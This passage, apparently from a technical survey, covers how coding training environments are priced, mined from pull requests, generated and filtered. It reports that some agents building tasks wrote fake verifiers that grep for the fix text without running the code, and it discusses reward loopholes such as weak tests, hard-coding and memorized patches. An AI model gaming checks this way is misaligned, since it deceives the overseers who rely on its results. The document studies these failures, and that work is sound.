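Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices put a typical task at $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

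A low-quality task can waste more money on computing than the developer paid for it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which itself sells environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training. At Xiaomi's $55 per group of attempts, that would buy more than 40 groups on the same task, so the estimate probably fits very long or heavily reused tasks best. Even a fraction of that amount could exceed the price of a broken $200 task. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry, reports that developers have begun to check whether purchased data improves a model, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be very poor.

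Total spending on environments is uncertain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and predicts that this will grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave that spending well short of $1 billion.

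The larger reported figures cover other services too. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor, a supplier of training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. Much of Mercor's business is paying experts to evaluate models' answers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but notes that nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

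Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to manage them and check that they aren't handing the work to a language model. One founder said the company could sell more tasks if it could make them fast enough at the quality customers expect. Money is probably not the tightest limit for the largest developers. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, far more than any estimate of spending on environments.

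### More tasks or better training

Xiaomi's results suggest that performance keeps improving with more training. As spending rose, the larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE, the benchmark with hand-written behavioural tests, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. But the curves track total spending within each run, so they don't show how much of the gain came from using a larger number of different tasks.

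*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) examined the effect of reusing math problems in training. When problems were scarce, results depended mainly on the total amount of training and much less on the number of distinct problems. Reusing each problem a moderate number of times worked well. Larger models also learned more from the same amount of data, though each increase in size brought a smaller improvement. If this carries over to code, a developer can get a lot of useful training from a modest collection of tasks, at least until the model has mastered them. Fewer studies have directly compared different numbers of coding tasks, but the developers of CodeMidas, a method for generating tasks, have done so.

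Liu and colleagues make the strongest case that the training procedure matters more than the number of tasks. They first checked whether existing procedures could teach a model just 160 tasks, all of which it could already solve at least some of the time. With two public procedures, the model's success rate reached about 70% before training became unstable. They then fixed a series of faults. For example, the model had been rewarded for malformed commands that the software silently corrected, and the program that generated attempts and the one that trained the model sometimes calculated different probabilities for the same text. After the fixes, the success rate reached almost 96%.

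They also explain why more tasks can't make up for a faulty procedure. Suppose that in each period the model learns a fraction *g* of the tasks it can't yet solve and loses a fraction *d* of those it can. The share it can solve then levels off at

$$\frac{g}{g+d}$$

If the model loses skills a tenth as fast as it gains them, it levels off at 91%, no matter how many tasks the developer adds.

Liu and colleagues used the improved procedure to train Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 public tasks, without changing the issues or the tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. FrogNano, a project that kept generating new tasks at a suitable difficulty, started from the same model and reported 61.5%, but needed about six times as many attempts. When Liu and colleagues tested FrogNano's model with their own software, it scored 60.4%. Although the two projects differ in many other ways, the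 result shows that a fairly small, unfiltered collection of tasks can support a large gain.

They then trained the same model on their 7,500 selected tasks, about twice as many as before and with better tests. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose another 3 points to 65.0%, but they had also used that benchmark to choose the best version of each model. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the two models tied at 38.3%. On the revised version, the model trained on more tasks scored slightly lower, 59.7% against 60.5%. It scored 3.3 points higher on the Python part, and all of the training tasks were in Python. For this model, more and cleaner tasks brought a much smaller gain than the first 3,606 had.

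Clean tasks also run out sooner. By step 250 the model had mastered 35.3% of the selected tasks, compared with 23.8% of a control set made up mostly of tasks that had failed the review. Removing flawed tasks helps the model learn faster, but it also leaves fewer tasks to train on.

The evidence for small collections of tasks comes from models that still had a lot to learn from them. Qwen3.5-4B failed more than half of SWE-bench Verified before training. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, and if it did equally well on a training collection, at most 5% of its groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures. No improvement in the training procedure would teach the model much from those tasks, so developers of models at that level need harder ones.

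## Building checkable tasks from existing repositories

SWE-bench turns pull requests into tasks, so no one has to write new problems, solutions or tests. The hard part is getting old code to run again. Newer pipelines cover thousands of repositories, too many to set up by hand, so language models do most of the setup.

A November 2023 pull request to Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling household devices, illustrates the steps. It addresses an issue requesting that the software recognize significant changes in a remote control's state. It adds a 27-line file that identifies these changes and a 62-line file of tests. Guo and colleagues included it in the 1,000 tasks they used to compare environment-building systems.

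### Choosing the pull requests

Researchers discard most pull requests before trying to run them. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, or about one task per 920 pull requests.

| Requirement | Pull requests left | Share kept | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (All collected) | 29,511,758 | – | 145,306 |
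| Changes or adds tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| Resolves a linked issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
| Repository is active enough | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| Code runs, and a test detects the fix | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

The Home Assistant change would pass the first three filters. Most other changes have no tests, and most of those with tests don't cite an issue that could serve as the problem statement. The activity filter saves work because every repository needs its own setup. In widely used languages, it requires at least 25 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 15 closed issues, which removes about four-fifths of the repositories but only a fifth of the candidate tasks.

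The pipeline then separates the tests from the fix by looking for words such as "test" in the file names. This works for Home Assistant, but some languages allow tests in the same file as the code they check, so the pipeline has to flag those tasks.

### Getting the old code to run

Next, the pipeline restores the code as it was before the change and installs the software it depends on. An agent reads the project's instructions, tries to install everything, and uses the error messages to correct its commands. It may choose the wrong version of the programming language, miss a system library, or find that a package is on a private server.

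Badertdinov and colleagues gave the agent one attempt per repository, using the most recent candidate change, and reused the result for older changes. Only 4,006 of the 21,692 repositories produced a task. More attempts would probably have produced many more. In a separate test on 103 tasks, their best agent succeeded 27% of the time, but with ten attempts per task it solved 63% of them at least once. Each attempt cost about 9 cents in model use, or $1,900 for the whole collection. Testing the candidates took more resources, requiring 583,809 builds and about 26,400 hours of machine time.

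Guo and colleagues save work by adapting environments that already run. For another Home Assistant change, an existing environment lacked only `pyrainbird`, a library for garden sprinklers, so their agent added one installation command. Across 200 tasks in ten languages, reuse raised the share of working environments from 38.0% to 46.5% and cut the average time by 19%.

C++ was the hardest language for their system. With Gemini 3 Flash, it got the tests to pass on the fixed code in 26% of C++ tasks, and only 7% of tasks also had tests that failed on the old code. For Python, the figures were 66% and 61%. Compilation ran out of memory in 22% of the C++ failures, including one on the game engine Godot. Another 20% involved unusual build systems, and 18% involved very large dependencies, such as those of robotics software. Missing system libraries caused 8%, and download timeouts caused 5%.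 Larger machines would fix the memory failures, but an agent would still have to work out unfamiliar build systems.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a pipeline that starts from a prepared base environment, uses templates for each language and build system, and looks up recipes that worked on earlier projects. Together, these techniques raised the build success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages.

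Better models help too. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a build agent on 152 tasks from established benchmarks. The agent built 79.6% of them with GPT-5 and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. But the problem isn't solved. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) reports that a specialized system built an average of 43.5 out of 54 repositories, while the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code averaged 23.5.

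### Running the tests before and after the fix

Once the code runs, the pipeline needs a command that starts the tests and a small program that reads the result of each one. It needs the individual results because the command can finish without an error even when no test has run. Kuaishou accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear in the output and repeated runs give the same results. In compiled languages, the pipeline must also rebuild the program after applying the fix, or the tests will run the old version.

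The pipeline then runs the tests with and without the developer's fix, as SWE-bench did, and drops the change if no test fails without the fix and passes with it. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the collection, ran only the test files from the pull request, while the second version runs the project's whole test suite and repeats the check three times.

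Many changes can't be made into tasks even when the environment works, because no test is found that detects the fix. The RepoLaunch pipeline started with 8,100 issues and their pull requests in six language groups, and 3,320 remained after it removed unclear issues. It built 2,698 of these and produced working test commands and result parsers for 2,418, but found a test that detected the fix for only 1,077. On benchmark tasks known to have such a test, RepoLaunch found it in 91.5% of cases, so most of the 1,341 lost at the last step probably had none. Model use cost $1.70 per attempted build, or about $5 per finished task.

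### The problem statement and the stored environment

The Home Assistant issue links to a page on the project's website explaining what "significant change" means. A model in a sandbox without internet access can't open the page, though it could probably infer the convention from similar files in the repository. Badertdinov and colleagues label tasks that depend on outside pages. They also use three language models to rate whether each issue is clear, and drop the task if any of the three rates the issue unclear.

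This filter misses many vague issues. Badertdinov and colleagues tested individual models against the human labels from the screening of SWE-bench. With the same prompt, the three models they chose caught 24%, 18% and 10% of the issues that people had called vague, so together they could catch at most 52%. The prompt used in the final pipeline was even more lenient.

A pipeline can also write a new problem statement. Kuaishou has a model describe the problem from the developer's fix, derive the requirements from the tests, and list the names the solution must use. This would have made pylint-4551 fair, because the statement would have mentioned `get_annotation`. But a model that sees the fix can reveal it in the statement. Badertdinov and colleagues used generated statements for more than 120,000 additional tasks from pull requests without a linked issue. They checked 509 statements made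 the same way and found that 23.0% revealed some implementation details and 2.4% gave away the solution.

Finally, the pipeline saves the environment as a machine image, so later changes to outside packages don't break the task. The 32,079 images take up 26.36 TiB, or a little over 0.8 GiB each. Kuaishou also deletes the repository's history, as Liu and colleagues do.

### What the before-and-after check leaves open

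Tests that fail before a fix and pass after it don't necessarily check the new behaviour. The Home Assistant tests are for a file that doesn't exist in the old code, so they can't run there, and pipelines such as RepoLaunch count that as a failure. If someone deleted every comparison from the tests, they would still fail before the fix and pass after it, and a function with the right name that did nothing useful would earn the full reward.

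### SWE-Universe's building agent

The Qwen team's pipeline in *SWE-Universe* gives each pull request to an agent that has a command line and special commands to apply and remove the developer's fix. The agent has to write a script that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. The script can run the developer's tests or, if those are hard to start, the agent can write its own. The pipeline runs the script on both versions and sends the agent back to revise it if either result is wrong, usually for up to around 100 turns. This checking and revision raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on one set of pull requests. The success rate was 78.4% on a separate benchmark of 320 pull requests and 75.9% in full production.

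Some agents satisfied the check with a fake verifier. For a bug in a Scala project, one script used `grep` to search the source files for pieces of the developer's fix. The script failed on the old code and passed on the new code without running either. As a training reward, it would accept broken code that contained the right text and reject a correct fix written differently.

A language model therefore acts as a detector during the building process, reading each script and rejecting fakes that don't run the code. On the 320-task benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scripts that passed the before-and-after check for 85.6% of the pull requests, but for only 75.6% after the detector removed the fakes. The gap was 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4 for the Qwen team's own model, which was trained on successful builds without fakes. Because the detector is a language model, some fakes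 probably get through.

The 75.9% yield is surprisingly high, given that RepoLaunch lost more than half of its working environments because no test detected the fix. If the Qwen team's pull requests were similar, its agent must have written its own tests for many of the tasks. The agent could see the developer's fix while writing them, which makes it easy to write a test that only that fix can pass.

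### From 2,438 tasks to 807,693

Several groups have built collections from real pull requests. OpenSWE, which *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes, is one of the largest public ones.

| Collection | Tasks or environments | Repositories | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 2,438 | 11 | Python |
| SWE-rebench (2025) | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python |
| MEnvData-SWE (2026) | 3,005 | 942 | 10 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | over 10,000 | thousands | 9 |
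| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 |
| OpenSWE (2026) | 45,320 | about 12,800 | Python |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 (2026) | over 100,000 | – | 12 |
| SWE-Universe (2026) | 807,693 | 52,960 | over 10 |

MEnvData-SWE comes from Guo and colleagues, and the developers of *GLM-5* built their environments with a pipeline based on RepoLaunch.

SWE-Universe's total includes 90,571 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, which SWE-rebench V2 counts separately. Without them, SWE-Universe has 717,122 tasks, about 22 times as many as SWE-rebench V2. The two projects started with similar numbers of pull requests. SWE-Universe filtered 33.3 million down to about a million, and SWE-rebench V2 filtered 29.5 million down to 584,000. Most of the difference therefore comes from the building stage, where SWE-Universe kept about 76% of its candidates and SWE-rebench V2 kept 7%. SWE-Universe kept more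 partly because it made a separate attempt for every pull request and partly because its rules were looser. SWE-rebench V2 required a developer's test to detect the fix, while SWE-Universe also accepted tests that its agent wrote.

### What kinds of software are missing

These filters favour popular, well-tested open-source projects whose developers discuss changes in public issues. Guo and colleagues required at least 1,000 stars. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript make up 47% of SWE-Universe, while C and C++, which are harder to build, make up less than 5%. Windows software is rare too. RepoLaunch turned 600 Windows issues into 65 tasks, and every model its developers tested scored lower on the Windows tasks than on the Linux ones.

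Mined tasks also tend to be small. The median change in SWE-rebench V2 affects 34 lines in three files, though a tenth of the changes affect more than 180 lines. Each project has to run in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services or an outside database. A company's internal software often needs these, and its code and issues are also usually private.

Licences narrow the choice further. Both versions of SWE-rebench use only projects with permissive licences, which let others copy and adapt the code with few conditions. Licences matter most for published collections, because each image contains a copy of the project. *SWE-Universe* lists filters for size, tests and linked issues, but none for licences.

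### Overlap with benchmarks and earlier training

A model's benchmark score means little if the same tasks were in its training data. The Qwen team removed pull requests that overlapped with known benchmarks. Reflection, an American company, describes a text filter in *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), the report on its first open model. The filter splits each task into overlapping seven-character strings. It then compares each training task with a benchmark task and removes the training task if at least 80% of the distinct strings found in either one are found in both. A reworded issue can pass this filter, so Reflection also looks for matching patches and task identities. But removing one Django pull request leaves other Django tasks in training, and a model trained on a project may do better there than on unfamiliar code.

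Deleting a repository's history from the sandbox doesn't remove what the model memorized during pretraining. The tasks in SWE-rebench V2 date from 2014 to 2025, and most of the fixes are part of public code that a model has probably been trained on. A model that reproduces a patch from memory earns the same reward as one that finds the bug, so training may strengthen recall instead of problem-solving. It's hard to measure how often this happens because a memorized patch can look identical to one the model worked out.

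Using recent pull requests reduces the risk. Badertdinov and colleagues keep adding new tasks to a benchmark that started with 294, and RepoLaunch's 1,077 tasks come from a few months of 2025 and 2026. Developers can't get hundreds of thousands of tasks this way, because there aren't enough new pull requests.

### How many of the tasks are usable

OpenSWE's developers built 45,320 environments and kept about 10,000 after removing trivial tasks and those whose issue didn't match the fix. *Change2Task* (2026) puts the cost of the collection at about $891,000, or $20 per environment built and $89 per environment kept. Liu and colleagues' audit, described earlier, kept 42% of the working tasks.

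The Qwen team had an agent assess its collection, SWE-Universe, and found about the same quality as in SWE-rebench. But the agent agreed with human labels only 78.7% of the time, and SWE-rebench has many flawed tasks. If filtering removed tasks from SWE-Universe at the same rate as from OpenSWE or Liu and colleagues' collection, between 180,000 and 340,000 would remain. This is a rough estimate, since each group applied different standards and SWE-Universe may have more tests written by a model. Even the low end, though, is several times the size of OpenSWE before filtering.

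Beam's developers went much further than the before-and-after check. Language models first reviewed each task's statement, tests and reference patch. They then reviewed the task again without the patch, answering each question three times, and a single negative answer led to rejection. Next, two agents worked in the task's environment. One looked for reasonable readings of the statement that the tests would reject and, where practical, wrote and ran a solution based on such a reading to prove that it failed. The other listed the requirements before it saw the tests, checked that each had a test, and then tried to pass the tests with an incomplete solution.

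The company Reflection filtered several million candidate tasks down to nearly one million. The tasks also covered mathematics, web search and other subjects, and many were too easy, so the share removed isn't an error rate for mined coding tasks. The starting pool included SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and MEnvData-SWE, and Reflection found that open-source environments in general needed extensive filtering for quality and difficulty before large-scale training.

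Imperfect tasks can still teach a model a lot. The Qwen team trained a model on 500,000 successful attempts at its tasks, which raised the model's score from 50.3% to just over 61% on SWE-bench Verified and from about 31% to 46% on a multilingual benchmark. In a separate reinforcement-learning run on these tasks, a smaller model improved from about 32% to 42% on the multilingual benchmark. *daVinci-Env* reports that results kept improving as the training data grew, though its models learned by imitating successful attempts, not from rewards.

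The largest collections therefore contain more usable tasks, but far fewer than their totals suggest, and the number falls as models improve. Reflection removed coding tasks that a reference model solved reliably and brought in a harder set for the last 17% of its training run. To get larger changes than most pull requests provide, it also had agents create new tasks by removing whole features from working projects.

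## Generating new tasks

When Reflection's agents remove a feature from a working project, they create a task that no developer posed. The project already runs, so nobody has to rebuild an old version, and the deleted code is a known solution. The agents still need tests that separate good repairs from bad ones. Methods for generating tasks differ mainly in where they get those tests.

### Planting bugs in working code

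Many projects already have a test suite that passes. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) installs such a project once, damages its code in many ways and runs the suite after each change. A change becomes a task if at least one test that used to pass now fails. A language model reads the change, one of the failing tests and the error output, and writes a bug report in the style of a GitHub issue. The model in training has to repair the code so that the tests pass again.

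The method produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. All the tasks from a project share one machine image, so the images take up 295 GB, compared with 26.36 TiB for SWE-rebench V2, which has fewer tasks. The table compares four ways of planting a bug. The last column gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate 507 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at tasks made that way.

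| How the bug gets into the code | Changes that broke a test | Model cost per change | Median lines changed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug to a function on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 | 8.8% |
| A program makes random edits | 40.2% | none | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 | 9.2% |

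The margins of error, 1.5 to 1.8 points, are too large to rank the bottom three methods. Even the low score for bugs planted on request could be partly due to chance.

The Qwen team's 800,000 tasks came from a larger version of this method. According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team started from SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and two other collections, whose environments and tests already worked, and extended the method to more than nine programming languages. The team kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. They also removed the test files that expose the bug, to discourage shortcuts.

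Tests for planted bugs are less likely to require an unstated function name, as the pylint test did, because the functions they call usually already exist in the project. But they can have the same gaps as any other suite. About half of the changes that Yang and colleagues tried broke no test, either because the change was harmless or because no test covered it. A suite that fails to catch a planted bug can also pass an incomplete repair.

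### Accidental bugs

Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes developers make. *BugPilot* (2025) describes a way to produce more natural bugs. It has coding agents add a feature to a project and keeps the changes that accidentally break existing tests. A model trained on 1,200 attempts to fix these bugs scored 2% better than one trained on 2,300 attempts to fix deliberately planted bugs.

The researchers also had a language model summarize the bugs in five datasets and sort them into ten categories. In a post about the work, Microsoft (2025) reports that the accidental bugs were more varied than the deliberate ones and closer to the human-made changes in SWE-bench Verified. This resemblance may partly explain the training results, because the researchers also tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified.

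*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) raises a related objection, that a prompted model can only plant the kinds of bug it has already learned. The paper instead trains the model on real fixes, so that it learns which mistakes developers make and can repeat them in new code.

### Taking the expected results from existing code

Bug insertion works only where a project has good tests. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to need only source code, so it makes its own tests. An agent picks a feature with a public interface, deletes the code behind it and writes a description of the behaviour to restore. It then runs the original code on a range of inputs and uses the results as the expected outputs, so the tests check whether a solution behaves like the deleted code.

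Next, an agent reviews every assertion and removes checks on details that the statement doesn't specify. For example, if the statement requires a certain type of error, the test checks the type but not the wording of the message. This rule would have caught the moto test that required a message the statement didn't specify.

The pipeline runs the tests in six fresh containers. They must fail in both containers that hold the incomplete code and pass in all four that hold the original. Agents then attempt the tasks, which serves three purposes:

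- One agent tries to recover the deleted code from compiled files, caches and other leftovers. If it succeeds, the pipeline rejects the task.
- Another agent reviews four attempts and looks for correct programs that failed or wrong ones that passed.
- A frontier model makes several attempts, and the pipeline keeps the task only if some pass and some fail.

This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 languages. The median reference solution has 142 lines, compared with 34 changed lines in SWE-rebench V2 and five in SWE-smith. Ye and colleagues used the tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

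They also trained the same model on smaller random subsets and on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the cleaning, container checks or filters. The scores for the unfiltered set can be calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Unseen CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
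| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on the 3,000 filtered tasks gave higher scores than training on the 8,000 unfiltered ones on both measures, and also on SWE-bench Pro, though there by less than 0.6 points. Even 1,000 filtered tasks gave slightly higher scores in the table than the 8,000 unfiltered ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from accurate tests, because the filters also removed tasks that the frontier model always or never solved, and MiMo would have learned nothing from many of those under GRPO.

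The benefit of more filtered tasks is less certain. Based on its settings, training appears to have used 32 tasks per step, so the 70 steps in the comparison would cover about 2,240 tasks. Unless the trainer discarded many groups, the run with 3,000 tasks did not use them all, and the run with 5,545 could have added little variety. Much of the gap of 1.5 to 2.7 points between these runs could therefore be chance, especially since Ye and colleagues report only one score per task set.

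### When the original code is wrong

If the expected outputs come from running a program, the tests treat that program's bugs as correct behavior. Suppose the original code treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't. A test based on its output will fail a program that correctly rejects 29 February 1900. Running the reference solution can't expose the error, because that solution produced the expected output. A reviewing agent might notice it, but the task statement also comes from the faulty code and may repeat the mistake.

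One way around this is to ask for an exact copy of an existing program's behavior, including its faults. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a working program and its documentation, and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. Agents make the tests by fuzzing, which means running the original on many generated inputs and recording what it does. It is fair to test strange outputs because the model can run the original program itself.

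The tests check only the program's behavior, so the model can organize its code in any way. Unlike human developers, models tend to put everything in one file, and the tests don't penalize this. ProgramBench is a benchmark, but Ye and colleagues mention a training method, MindForge, that also has models rebuild programs from compiled versions and documentation.

### Letting a model write the solution and the tests

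Work at the command line, such as configuring a server or cleaning up a data file, often has no code base or test suite to start from. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds tasks from data-science notebooks, a collection of expert-written commands, and questions and answers from sites such as Stack Overflow. One agent turns each example into a draft task, and a second writes the instructions, the environment, a solution and the tests. The pipeline checks that no test passes before any work is done and that every test passes after the solution runs.

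These checks can miss a requirement missing from the instructions, because the same agent wrote the solution and the tests and made the same assumption in both. Shen and colleagues therefore had another agent examine the tasks that every attempt had failed, and removed the 94 it found to have design flaws, about 2% of all the tasks. The true share is probably higher, because this review doesn't cover tasks where an attempt happened to guess the unstated requirement, or tasks with tests that are too easy to pass.

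The final collection has 4,567 tasks. After training on it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 40% to 43% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has only 89 tasks, so the gain is fewer than three tasks. The best run of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reached 12%, about 3.3 times its original score.

Contest problems allow a more independent check, comparing a fast solution with a slow one as described earlier. Zhou and colleagues have a model change the conditions of an existing Codeforces problem and write both solutions to the new problem. In one new problem, each move flips every 0 and 1 in one row or column of a rectangle, and the program must find the fewest moves that leave 1s along the border and 0s inside, ignoring the corners. They removed 27% of the problems based on the comparison.

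Experts judged 61.6% of the generated problems good enough for training, but only 3.2% good enough for a top international contest. About 23% of the problems that passed the automatic check had a novel element, and most of the rest recombined familiar techniques. A model could not replace the experts because its quality ratings had almost no correlation with theirs (0.07, compared with 0.71 between experts).

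In about 4% of cases, the model wrote a valid problem that it couldn't solve, so a model can write tasks beyond its own ability. But only around 5% of the problems had a solve rate between 10% and 50%. Most of the others would provide few mixed groups of passing and failing attempts for training that model.

### Adjusting tasks during training

A pipeline can measure how often the model solves a task and rewrite the task if the rate is too high or too low. Shen and colleagues did this to some of their tasks. Simplifying tasks that were too hard raised the median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. Making easy tasks harder lowered it from 83% to 69%, and only 60% of the tasks moved in the intended direction.

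In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of adjustment throughout training. A separate model read a real project and wrote an issue, a reference patch and hidden tests. If the task passed the usual before-and-after check, the model in training attempted it several times. In the first four rounds, the target was a 50% success rate, and the pipeline revised or dropped tasks that missed it.

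One task, involving the Python library optbinning, is to find the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the data. Kim and colleagues show three versions of the task statement, all with the same patch and tests. The model never solved the task with the first version, which leaves out whether points on the boundary count. It solved the task half the time with the second, which specifies this, and every time with the third, which names the class, the method and an input that causes a crash.

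The first version was unfair, and we can't tell an unfair task from a hard one by its success rate alone. A statement that leaves a detail open could reach the 50% target if the model guesses correctly half the time, and training would then reward lucky guesses. The tests also had gaps. Kim and colleagues matched the requirements in the statements to the tests and found that, in every round, an average of less than 38% of the requirements had at least one test.

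Each of the five rounds added about 300 tasks. Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 49.1% in the first round, and then to 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. In a control run, training the same model on about 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty raised its score to 48.0%, so the first batch of generated tasks was about as useful as real ones.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model on 1,500 real tasks and reported scores of 48.0% to 53.4% for those runs, at least 8 points below the final score with generated tasks. But the generated tasks got harder as the model improved, while the real ones were apparently selected only once. The gap may therefore come from matching the tasks' difficulty to the model's ability, which a developer could also do with a large enough collection of real tasks.

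A first try at the fifth round brought smaller gains than the earlier rounds, so Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger task-writing model and aimed for success rates of at most 50%. The new tasks included more feature requests and performance work, and the share of bug fixes fell to 41%, from 85% in the first round. The model being trained also got twice as many turns per attempt. Any of these changes could have revived its progress.

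### FrogNano and Arctic-SWE

The Arctic-SWE run on existing tasks, described earlier, reached about the same score from the same model with about a sixth of the attempts.

| | FrogNano | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | About 1,500, generated during training | 3,606 from an existing collection |
| Attempts | 256,000 | 43,520 |
| Score before training | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Best score | 61.5% | 62.0% |
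| Test conditions | 500 tasks, up to 150 turns | 483 tasks, up to 100 turns |

This shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can reach about 62% on SWE-bench Verified without newly generated tasks. But the projects also used different agent software and training procedures, so the result doesn't show that generated tasks are worth less than existing ones. A fair comparison would require training the same model on both sets of tasks with the same procedure.

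The counts of attempts aren't quite comparable either. The Arctic-SWE figure counts attempts only up to the best version of the model, although training continued. The average score between steps 300 and 500 was 58.4%. The FrogNano figure covers all five rounds but leaves out the attempts used to measure the difficulty of new tasks.

The existing collection, R2E-Gym, takes its fixes from real changes to code, but Kim and colleagues note that its problem statements and some of its tests are generated. The comparison is therefore not between artificial tasks and human ones.

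The Arctic-SWE model's score had fallen to the mid-to-high 50s by step 500, while FrogNano's rose in every round. Fresh tasks may help a model keep improving after it has learned most of a fixed collection, but the differences in procedure could also explain the contrast. Whether fresh tasks help matters most for models that already solve nearly all existing tasks, and a comparison of two 4-billion-parameter models can't answer that question.

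### Self-play

In self-play, one model both poses the tasks and solves them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) applies this to short Python programs, with no human-written tasks. In one type of task, the model proposes a program and an input, the Python interpreter computes the output, and the model then has to predict that output without running the program. In the other two types, the model has to find an input that produces a given output or write a program that fits a set of examples. The expected outputs are reliable because they come from the interpreter. But Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that someone who learned only from a Python interpreter could master the language and still know nothing of what real code bases contain.

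They therefore moved self-play into real projects. In its first role, the model works out how to run a project's tests, plants a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. A script confirms that the bug makes enough of the original tests fail and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug. In its second role, the model gets the damaged project and the reversed test changes, which show what the repaired code must do. It gets no written issue, because Wei and colleagues had no good automatic way to judge the quality of one. The code left by a failed repair can serve as a new, more complicated bug.

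The reward for posing a bug depends on how many repair attempts succeed. With the settings that Wei and colleagues used, a bug that fails the checks earns −1, and a valid bug that every attempt or no attempt repairs earns −0.8. If only some of the attempts succeed, and *s* is their share, the reward is

$$r = 1-1.8\,s$$

With eight attempts, a bug earns 0.775 if one attempt succeeds and 0.1 if four do. This seems to favour the hardest bugs, but a very hard bug usually defeats all eight attempts. If the model repairs a valid bug with probability *p* on each of *G* independent attempts, the average reward is

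$$1-1.8\left[p+(1-p)^G\right]$$

| Chance of repairing the bug | Average reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | −0.68 |
| 10% | +0.05 |
| 25% | +0.37 |
| 50% | +0.09 |
| 75% | −0.35 |
| 90% | −0.62 |

The proposer's average reward is highest when the solver repairs the bug about 26% of the time. At that rate, about 91% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so the bugs that earn the proposer the most reward are also useful for training the solver.

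The formula doesn't reward variety, however. When prompted simply to add a bug, the model ended up planting superficial one-line bugs, from which it learned little. Prompting it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project improved the results.

Self-play raised the starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model in the same environments on issues and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher throughout training, even though both benchmarks use written issues and it had never trained on one. It also did better than a model trained only on bugs from earlier rounds of self-play, which suggests that new bugs helped.

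The advantage over human tasks may come partly from fairer grading. The self-play model can see the tests that define the repair, so it can't fail because of an unstated requirement, as often happens with tests from pull requests. But visible tests also make hard-coding easier.

The method still depends on human work because it starts from real projects that already have tests. The model can earn a reward only for bugs that a test can detect, so training doesn't encourage it to create tasks about readable code or a clear layout.

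## Rewards that add to or replace tests

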